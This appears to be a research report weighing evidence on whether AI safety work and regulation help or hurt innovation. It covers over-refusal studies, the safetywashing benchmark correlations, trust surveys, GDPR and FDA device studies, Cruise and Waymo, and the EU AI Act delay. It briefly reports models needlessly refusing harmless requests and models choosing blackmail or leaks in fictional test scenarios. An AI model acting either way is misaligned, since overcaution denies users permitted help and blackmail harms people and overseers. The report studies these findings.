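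*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was both safer on such questions and more helpful than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, but OpenAI also ran controlled experiments, with similar results. This is some of the best recent evidence for the politicians' claim, because a better safety method both improved the product and reduced harm.

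Changes that need fewer resources also help. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models learn to react to alarming words from stock refusal phrases in their training data. Models trained only on the reasons for refusing made fewer needless refusals, with little loss of safety. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes training a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. This balanced safety and usefulness better than two earlier methods, but the models still refused a noticeable number of harmless requests.

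### Are safer agents worse at their jobs?

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared agents' safety scores with their success at 40 customer-service tasks. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found no clear link in either direction. But they had only about 20 models, so they would probably have missed anything but a strong link.

One apparent pattern in a small sample had already disappeared when more models were tested. Among the first seven models, those that refused to carry out harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour by other agents (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

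This kind of comparison cannot show how much safety training reduces an agent's performance, because the models also differ in many other ways. A direct test would train two copies of the same agent, one with a particular safeguard and one without, and give both the same work.

### Safety scores and "safetywashing"

If a company's new model gets better safety scores than the old one, the company may have done more safety work, or it may just have built a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out how to tell these apart:

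1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capability, including mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score, using a statistical method that finds the single scale on which the models differ most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

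| Safety test (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising moral rules (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 29% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
| Avoiding sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
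| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety tests were hard to distinguish from capability tests, which agreed with each other by 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

A high correlation between a model's capability and its score on a safety test gives some support to the view that safety and innovation go together, but it weakens the case that safety work deserves the credit. If a bigger model avoids more misconceptions only because it knows more, its developer can report progress on safety without having done any safety work. The correlation also does not show that safety work makes models more capable, which a company would want to know before paying for that work.

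The negative correlations fit the strict definition of complementary rather well, even though they look worse for the claim. A safeguard against biological weapons is worth little on a model that knows no biology, but its value rises with the model's knowledge, at least to the public. The figure of −88% is not surprising in itself, because the test covers hazardous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that know less. It does not measure whether safeguards would stop a model from sharing what it knows.

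Later studies have mostly confirmed that safety tests measure very different things. Desai and colleagues found that scores on ethics tests still rose with capability, while scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour fell sharply. They also examined a well-known bias test in which models read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and are asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and scores on this test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model.

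Tests of model behaviour give a less clear picture, and developers cannot assume that more capable models will behave better. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found almost no relation between general capability and safety (a correlation of 0.10). Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when they expanded the sample from 21 models to 40.

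### Do people use AI because they trust it?

Safety work might also help AI spread by winning people's trust, even if it leaves the product unchanged. Surveys give this idea only limited support.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is one of the largest international studies of trust in AI. According to BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*, 58% of respondents considered AI untrustworthy, more than in a similar study before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Yet two-thirds used it regularly, and 83% expected it to bring a wide range of benefits. Only 43% thought their country's existing laws on AI were sufficient.

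AI use has kept growing. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026) reports that 74% of people said they used AI, up from 62% a year earlier, based on nearly 40,000 interviews in 44 countries. But a 32-country survey by Ipsos (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had barely moved since a jump between 2022 and 2023, around the arrival of ChatGPT. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, but growing trust can't easily explain a 12-point rise in use in one year if attitudes were nearly flat.

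Worry does not seem to keep people away from AI. In the Ipsos survey, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and also the most likely to be excited about it (56%).

Comparisons between countries give more support to the trust argument. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust and use AI more. They also know more about it and say they have benefited more from it, so trust may be as much a result of using AI as a cause.

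Trust in regulators is a poor guide to which products people use. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The leading models are nevertheless American. Customers who would feel safer with a European model may have no equally good one to choose.

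Defenders of the trust argument could reply that these surveys count users but don't measure whether they rely on AI for anything important, such as handling their money. Research World says concerns are holding consumers back from this kind of use. That is plausible, but people who mention a worry to an interviewer might not use AI more even if the worry went away.

A survey of this kind cannot separate cause from effect. An experiment could, by offering customers, at random, the same agent with or without a safety certificate and recording how much they let it do. A third group would need a safer agent with no certificate. Otherwise a company might learn only that labels increase adoption, which a convincing label could do even for an unsafe product, harming the people who relied on it.

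### Safety for users and safety for others

The most useful way to sort safety measures is by whom they protect, because users have much more reason to pay for measures that protect themselves than for those that protect strangers.

| Safety work | Mainly protects | What a typical user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions and inventing fewer facts | Users | Better answers |
| Resisting instructions that attackers hide in emails or web pages | Users | An agent that is harder to hijack |
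| Reducing sycophancy | Users | More honest answers, which some people like less |
| Refusing to help with fraud or harassment | Others | Nothing, or an occasional needless refusal |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Others | Nothing, unless the user is a biologist |
| Containing and monitoring models during training | Others, and the developer | Higher prices or a later release |

InstructGPT belongs almost entirely in the first row. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and the resulting model followed most instructions even when they could lead to harm. When researchers told it to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did, so the instruction-following that made it more useful also made it easier to misuse.

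Agents can also protect their users without protecting anyone else. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94% of hidden instructions from attackers, but when users themselves asked for harmful tasks, it met 58% of the criteria for completing them. Llama-3.1-8B resisted only 32% of the attacks but met 11% of the criteria. The 11% figure may partly reflect incompetence, because the test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Still, a company that picks an agent for its security learns little about whether it would help a user cause harm.

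Demand for safety also depends on the customer. A person chatting at home may not care whether a model can produce racist jokes, but a bank that puts the same model on its website cares a great deal and will pay for one that refuses. Business customers therefore create demand for some safeguards that protect other people, as long as the harm would embarrass the business or cost it money.

Few customers demand biological safeguards. Most users never trigger them, they slow biologists down, and the people they might save don't know they are at risk. Developers still build them, out of conscience or fear of a disaster, but a rival that left them out would lose few sales. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken the safeguards whose failure could do the most harm, unless the law requires every developer to include them.

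## What has regulation done to innovation?

In the best-studied cases, regulation has reduced innovation mainly among small and new firms, and some rules have moved research towards cleaner or safer products. Costly approval before sale and uncertainty about what the law requires seem to harm innovation most. The strongest studies are about labour law, pollution, data protection and medical devices, so their results only partly apply to frontier AI.

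### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law is a good test of whether exempting small firms gives them a reason to stay small, because several duties begin only when a company reaches 50 employees. It must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen examined the tax and patent records of 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to file patents, but the share of firms filing them dropped sharply just below 50 employees.

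Firms of that size might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the three economists also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their products grew. A market that was 10% larger usually led to about 1.1% more patents, but there was no such increase among firms with 45 to 49 employees. They apparently passed up chances to innovate because growth would have taken them over the limit.

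Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the effect on the whole country. The duties worked like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. This estimate is much less certain than the drop below 50 employees. Allowing for error in the size of the implied tax, the middle half of the possible results ranges from about a 1% to a 10% reduction in innovation. The model also includes only the cost of the duties, not whatever workers gain from them.

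The harm was confined to patents for incremental improvements. Firms produced as many radical inventions as before, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the limit wants to end up well above it.

If a law applied only above a certain size, a startup that builds products on someone else's AI model might stay small to avoid it, as some French firms stay at 49 employees to avoid rules that start at 50. A frontier developer is unlikely to do this, because it cannot compete at the frontier while staying small, and it would gain far more from growing than it would save by avoiding a duty to publish a safety framework. California's exemption for smaller developers therefore probably discourages little frontier research, though a law with much heavier duties or a lower limit might discourage more.

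### Can strict rules make firms more innovative?

In 1991 the business economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Pollution is often a sign of waste, so a company that has to reduce it may discover a cheaper way to work. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, a review by Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), distinguishes three versions of the idea:

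- **Weak:** well-designed rules lead to more innovation, which may or may not pay for itself.
- **Strong:** the innovation often saves firms more than the rules cost them.
- **Narrow:** rules that set a goal and let firms choose the method produce more innovation than rules that prescribe the method.

Critics asked why a company would need a law to make it do something profitable. Porter replied that companies do not always make the best choices. Later economists suggested several reasons for this. For example, managers may keep putting off investments that cost money now and pay off later. A company may also hold back because rivals would copy its invention. If a law makes all of them invest, they can all end up better off.

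The weak version of the Porter hypothesis has good support. In one of the studies that Ambec and colleagues reviewed, a 1% rise in spending on pollution control was associated with a 0.15% rise in research spending, but no clear change in the total number of patents. Studies that counted only environmental patents mostly found an increase. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and also found that regulation generally increased green innovation.

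The evidence for the strong version is poor. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions or countries than for firms or industries. They considered this pattern consistent with the strong version, since a country can gain over time even if some of its firms lose. That is possible, but mostly insignificant results are weak support for it.

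*Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, by Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, also found that the effect depended on firm size. Stricter policy reduced the productivity of heavily polluting firms more than that of cleaner ones, but large polluters gained. The paper attributes this to their easier access to finance and greater ability to innovate.

Pollution and biological misuse of AI both mostly harm outsiders, so the weak version probably applies to such misuse too. A law that requires safeguards against it should lead developers to do more research on those safeguards. Politicians' claim that safety regulation is good for growth depends on the strong version, which has much less support even in the field it came from.

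The narrow version is harder to apply to AI. A regulator can tell a power station to emit less sulphur and let its engineers decide how, because the regulator can measure the emissions. Nobody can yet measure the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Regulators therefore have to prescribe procedures, such as particular tests, or let companies choose their own goals.

In the 1970s, American air pollution rules were stricter for new power plants than for existing ones, and electricity companies kept their old plants running longer. If an AI law applied only to new models, developers could similarly keep updating an old model to avoid the tests for a new one.

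### Apps and investment after the GDPR

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies anywhere that process the personal data of people in the EU. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones then fell by 47%. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so the missing ones included some that would have succeeded. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

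These figures are probably too high. In a response to the paper, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that it had no comparison group and that Google was removing many apps at the time for not meeting newer technical standards, a requirement it had announced in December 2017. More than a month before the law took effect, Google's store lost over 116,000 apps in a single day. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, continuing an earlier decline.

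Apple is also an imperfect comparison because it charges developers a yearly fee, so it had fewer neglected apps to lose. But if the GDPR had driven out a third of all apps, one would expect a clearer effect at Apple.

A 2019 survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues is better evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. More than a third did not know the details of the law well enough. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the harm. It also did not measure what users gained from better privacy.

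Research on venture capital, or investment in young companies, has a stronger design because it compares Europe with the United States. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found that European startups received fewer and smaller investments after the law took effect. DCI, which helped fund the research, reported that the number of deals a month fell by 26% and the average amount per deal by 34%, but acknowledged that the long-run effect was unclear.

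A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), examined which investors had pulled back. American investors led 21% fewer deals in the EU, relative to deals in American startups. Deals led by European investors fell by 13%, but this could have been chance. American investors also joined more deals led by a European investor, possibly because they wanted a partner who understood the local rules.

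This pattern suggests that uncertainty was an important part of the problem, because American and European investors would have had less reason to react so differently if only cost had mattered. The GDPR used broad principles that courts had not yet interpreted. Many small companies planned to rely on how large platforms such as Google and Facebook complied, but those platforms often announced their plans only around the day the law took effect.

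The figures may exaggerate Europe's loss. If the law led American investors to move money from European startups to American ones, it also raised investment in the comparison group, which widens the gap. The data also end in 2019, so they cannot show whether investors came back once the rules were clearer.

These results are more relevant to small companies that use AI, especially with personal data, than to frontier developers, which can hire their own lawyers and often deal with regulators directly.

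### Looser rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. For the riskiest, Class III, a company usually needs clinical evidence and full approval to sell a device. For Class II, it usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for Class I, it generally only registers its factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device. Class II review also delayed sales by ten months on average.

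The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared devices before and after such moves with similar devices whose class did not change.

| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least 140% more | 62% more, but not a clear effect in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | 600% more by FDA submissions, from 0.1 a year | 72% more by patents |
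| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious harm to patients | No clear change, though hospital stays may have risen | 61–71% fewer hospital stays |

The percentages for Class III devices come from only 12 types of device, and they are large partly because the starting numbers were small. The pattern is still convincing, because innovation had not been rising faster in these devices before the FDA changed their class. Companies with the least experience of FDA approval submitted about 850% more new devices after the change, compared with 50% more for the most experienced companies.

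The improvement in safety is more surprising. Rogers's explanation is that meeting the Class II requirements had given companies a defence in court against injured patients. Once they lost it, they had more to fear from lawsuits and did more to prevent injuries. Two further results support this. Safety improved mostly at large companies, which have enough money to be worth suing. When the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, safety did not change, because those companies had already lost the defence.

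Rogers's safety results have limits. The FDA chose devices that it already considered fairly safe, and injury reports are an imperfect count of actual injuries. Matthew Fiedler of Brookings, commenting on an earlier version, called the injury results for Class III devices mixed and somewhat noisy (Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*).

Moving a type of device from Class III to Class II tended to make it safer only if the type had existed for more than about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. Companies and regulators are still discovering how newer devices can fail, so testing them before sale is more useful.

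This study is the most relevant of the group to approval rules for frontier AI, and it supports both sides. Requiring approval before sale can greatly reduce innovation, especially by newcomers. But the devices that did well without it were old and well understood, while frontier models are new and each generation can do things earlier ones could not. Thirty years would be too long to wait with AI, because common faults show up much faster in a model with hundreds of millions of users than in a spinal implant. Rare and severe failures may still take a long time to appear.

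Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for tests if a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. If $10 billion of damage would bankrupt a company, it would pay no more for causing $1 trillion. Rogers suggests making small device companies buy insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check that the devices are safe. The same rule could work for moderate AI accidents, but no insurer could cover the worst ones.

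### Cruise and Waymo

Within AI, Cruise and Waymo can be compared because both ran robotaxis (taxis without a human driver) in the same city under the same regulators. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said that the cars were not safe for the public, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and that the company had not disclosed the dragging when they first met. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned the next month.

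General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident was therefore not the only cause, but losing more than a year of driverless service to a rival must have made both problems worse.

Waymo kept its permits and expanded. It was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to a November 2026 Fortune report, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo chose the comparison, but a difference that large over so many miles is hard to attribute to that choice alone.

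Despite Waymo's good record, California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody had crashed or been hurt, but it then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which has no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

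California restricted Waymo much less than Cruise. Waymo lost access to freeways but kept running on city streets, so it could still earn money and collect data while it worked on the fault. Regulators can limit a restriction in this way when they know where a system fails. They doubted what Cruise was telling them, so they had less reason to trust it with any driverless service.

The history of Waymo and Cruise supports the argument that safety helps a business survive. It also goes against the idea that one company's accident will ruin a whole industry, since Waymo grew after Cruise's accident. But this compares only two companies, which also differed in their technology and in how long their owners were willing to fund them. Waymo's owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, could afford to wait.

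Robotaxis are also easier to regulate than frontier models. A crash happens in a particular place, usually has a known victim and can be measured against a known number of miles driven. A regulator can ban a car from a freeway, but it is hard to ban a general-purpose model from one dangerous subject without affecting the rest of what it does. A developer's record of catastrophes per million uses would be little help in estimating the risk of a kind of catastrophe that has not happened yet. Cruise's experience of withholding information is more relevant to frontier AI, whose regulators depend even more on what developers tell them.

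### Why the EU postponed part of the AI Act

In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act nine days before some of its main duties were due to apply. The new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as managing risks, keeping technical records and making sure people can oversee the system.

| High-risk systems | Examples | Old date | New date |
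|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | AI used in hiring, education, migration or access to essential services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | Lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

"High-risk" here refers to how people use a system, not to frontier AI, so a simple program that sorts job applications can count. The postponed parts of the Act, listed in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, do not include the duties for developers of general-purpose models. The postponement is therefore not evidence that Europe gave up on regulating frontier models.

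The practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. These standards are supposed to tell companies how to meet the law's general requirements, and the extra time allows the EU's standards committee to publish them (the legal blog Data Protection Report, 2026). The European Commission had originally proposed that duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with final deadlines in case they were late (CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*). The final law uses those deadlines as the starting dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but if the standards are late again, companies could face the same problem in 2027.

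Supporters of the change also said it would simplify the law and protect European competitiveness. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also says the law kept its basic approach of matching rules to risk. Duties that would have been too expensive for a company in 2026 will probably still be too expensive in 2027, unless the standards make them easier to meet.

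The case for waiting until standards exist is strong. Without them, companies would have had to guess what the law required, as many did with the GDPR. The competitiveness argument had much less evidence, because nobody could measure the effect of duties that had never applied. Expecting a law can also reduce investment, but Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the GDPR reduced it much less in the two years before it took effect than afterwards. The AI Act may be different, because companies have watched it closely from the start, while public interest in the GDPR was low until the last few months before it took effect.

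Because the dates changed so late, some companies had already paid to comply and gained nothing from the delay, while those that had waited saved money. If another late delay seems likely, fewer companies will prepare early.

Neither of the strongest recent studies, by Jia and colleagues (2025) and by Rogers (2025), is about AI law. A similar study of the AI Act could compare investment in European companies that make high-risk systems with investment in companies whose AI falls just outside that definition. It would need data from after December 2027.

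### What do AI rules cost?

The European Commission estimates that complying with the Act will cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). This is a trade news report of an official forecast made before the duties applied, so the real costs may differ considerably. For a startup with one such system, the extra cost would be about 1% of a yearly budget of €3 million, or 8% to 13% of a budget of €300,000.

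Even the higher figure is several hundred times smaller than the average cost of getting a Class II medical device through the FDA. The comparison is inexact because the device companies counted everything they spent on dealing with the FDA. But if the Commission's estimate is even roughly right, paperwork alone is unlikely to affect AI startups as much as approval affected device makers. Delay and legal uncertainty still could, and the estimate does not measure their cost.

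The Commission's figure is of little use for frontier developers because it covers a different kind of duty. As a rough guide to scale, if a developer employed 100 people full time to write its safety framework, report incidents and answer regulators, at $500,000 each including overheads, it would spend $50 million a year.

| Cost to a frontier developer | Share |
|---|---|
| 100 compliance staff, if the company spends $10 billion a year | 0.5% of its spending |
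| The same staff at one of the four largest American AI companies | About 0.03% of its infrastructure spending |
| A two-week pause in training | About 4% of a year's training time |
| Monitoring of the kind OpenAI introduced in 2026 | About 20% on top of the computing power of the monitored models |

The second row uses Kratsios's report that four companies plan to spend almost $700 billion in a year, an average of about $175 billion each. A developer with a $10 billion budget would need 1,000 compliance staff to spend 5% of it on them.

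Publishing a framework and reporting incidents, as California requires, are therefore very cheap for a frontier developer, while real safeguards and delays cost far more. OpenAI adopted its pauses and monitoring voluntarily, so their cost is not a cost of regulation, but it shows roughly what a law requiring the same measures would cost. Politicians probably disagree about whether AI rules are nearly free or ruinous because some are thinking of the paperwork and others of a long delay.

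### Which features of a rule matter?

The fixed costs of regulation are a serious problem for startups that build on AI and a minor one for frontier developers, who already spend billions on each generation of models. Legislators who exempt small companies could increase the duties gradually as a company grows, to avoid another cluster of firms at 49 employees.

Delay would matter more for frontier AI than for most other products. A type of medical device may stay on sale for decades, so a ten-month review takes up little of that time. A frontier model released ten months late would compete with newer models from companies not subject to the rule. Regulators could reduce the delay by testing a model while the developer is still working on it, which requires access before release. They could also approve a company's testing process once and then inspect it, instead of approving each model.

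Clear rules help, especially for investors who don't know the local law. Ambec and colleagues also cite research that found more environmental innovation where policies were stable, regardless of how strict they were. But a clear rule can still be harmful. The French 50-employee limit is very clear, and firms stayed below it because they knew exactly what crossing it would cost them.

What a rule covers determines who has a reason to avoid it and how. A rule that applies only to large companies can discourage smaller ones from growing, and one that applies only to new products can keep old ones in use. A rule that applies only in one country or region can send investment elsewhere, as the GDPR seems to have done with American investment. Frontier AI developers could not easily avoid a law in a market as large as the EU, but if a small country passed one, they might release their models there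 later.

These features help explain why the results differ so much. Class III approval combined a high fixed cost with a long delay, and innovation rose sharply when the FDA removed the requirement. Environmental rules often let firms choose their own methods and covered established companies that could afford research, and their average effect on competitiveness was close to zero. American and European laws on frontier AI are more like the environmental rules, because they require frameworks and reports from a few very large companies but no licence before release. They should reduce innovation only slightly, though they leave most decisions about risk to the developers.

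A law that barred developers from releasing a model until it passed an outside test would be closer to Class III approval. The medical evidence suggests that such a law could be expensive and would be most useful while the technology is new. Rogers could count injuries to see whether patients were safer without Class III approval, but governments could not wait for a similar count before deciding whether to relax rules on biological weapons or loss of control.
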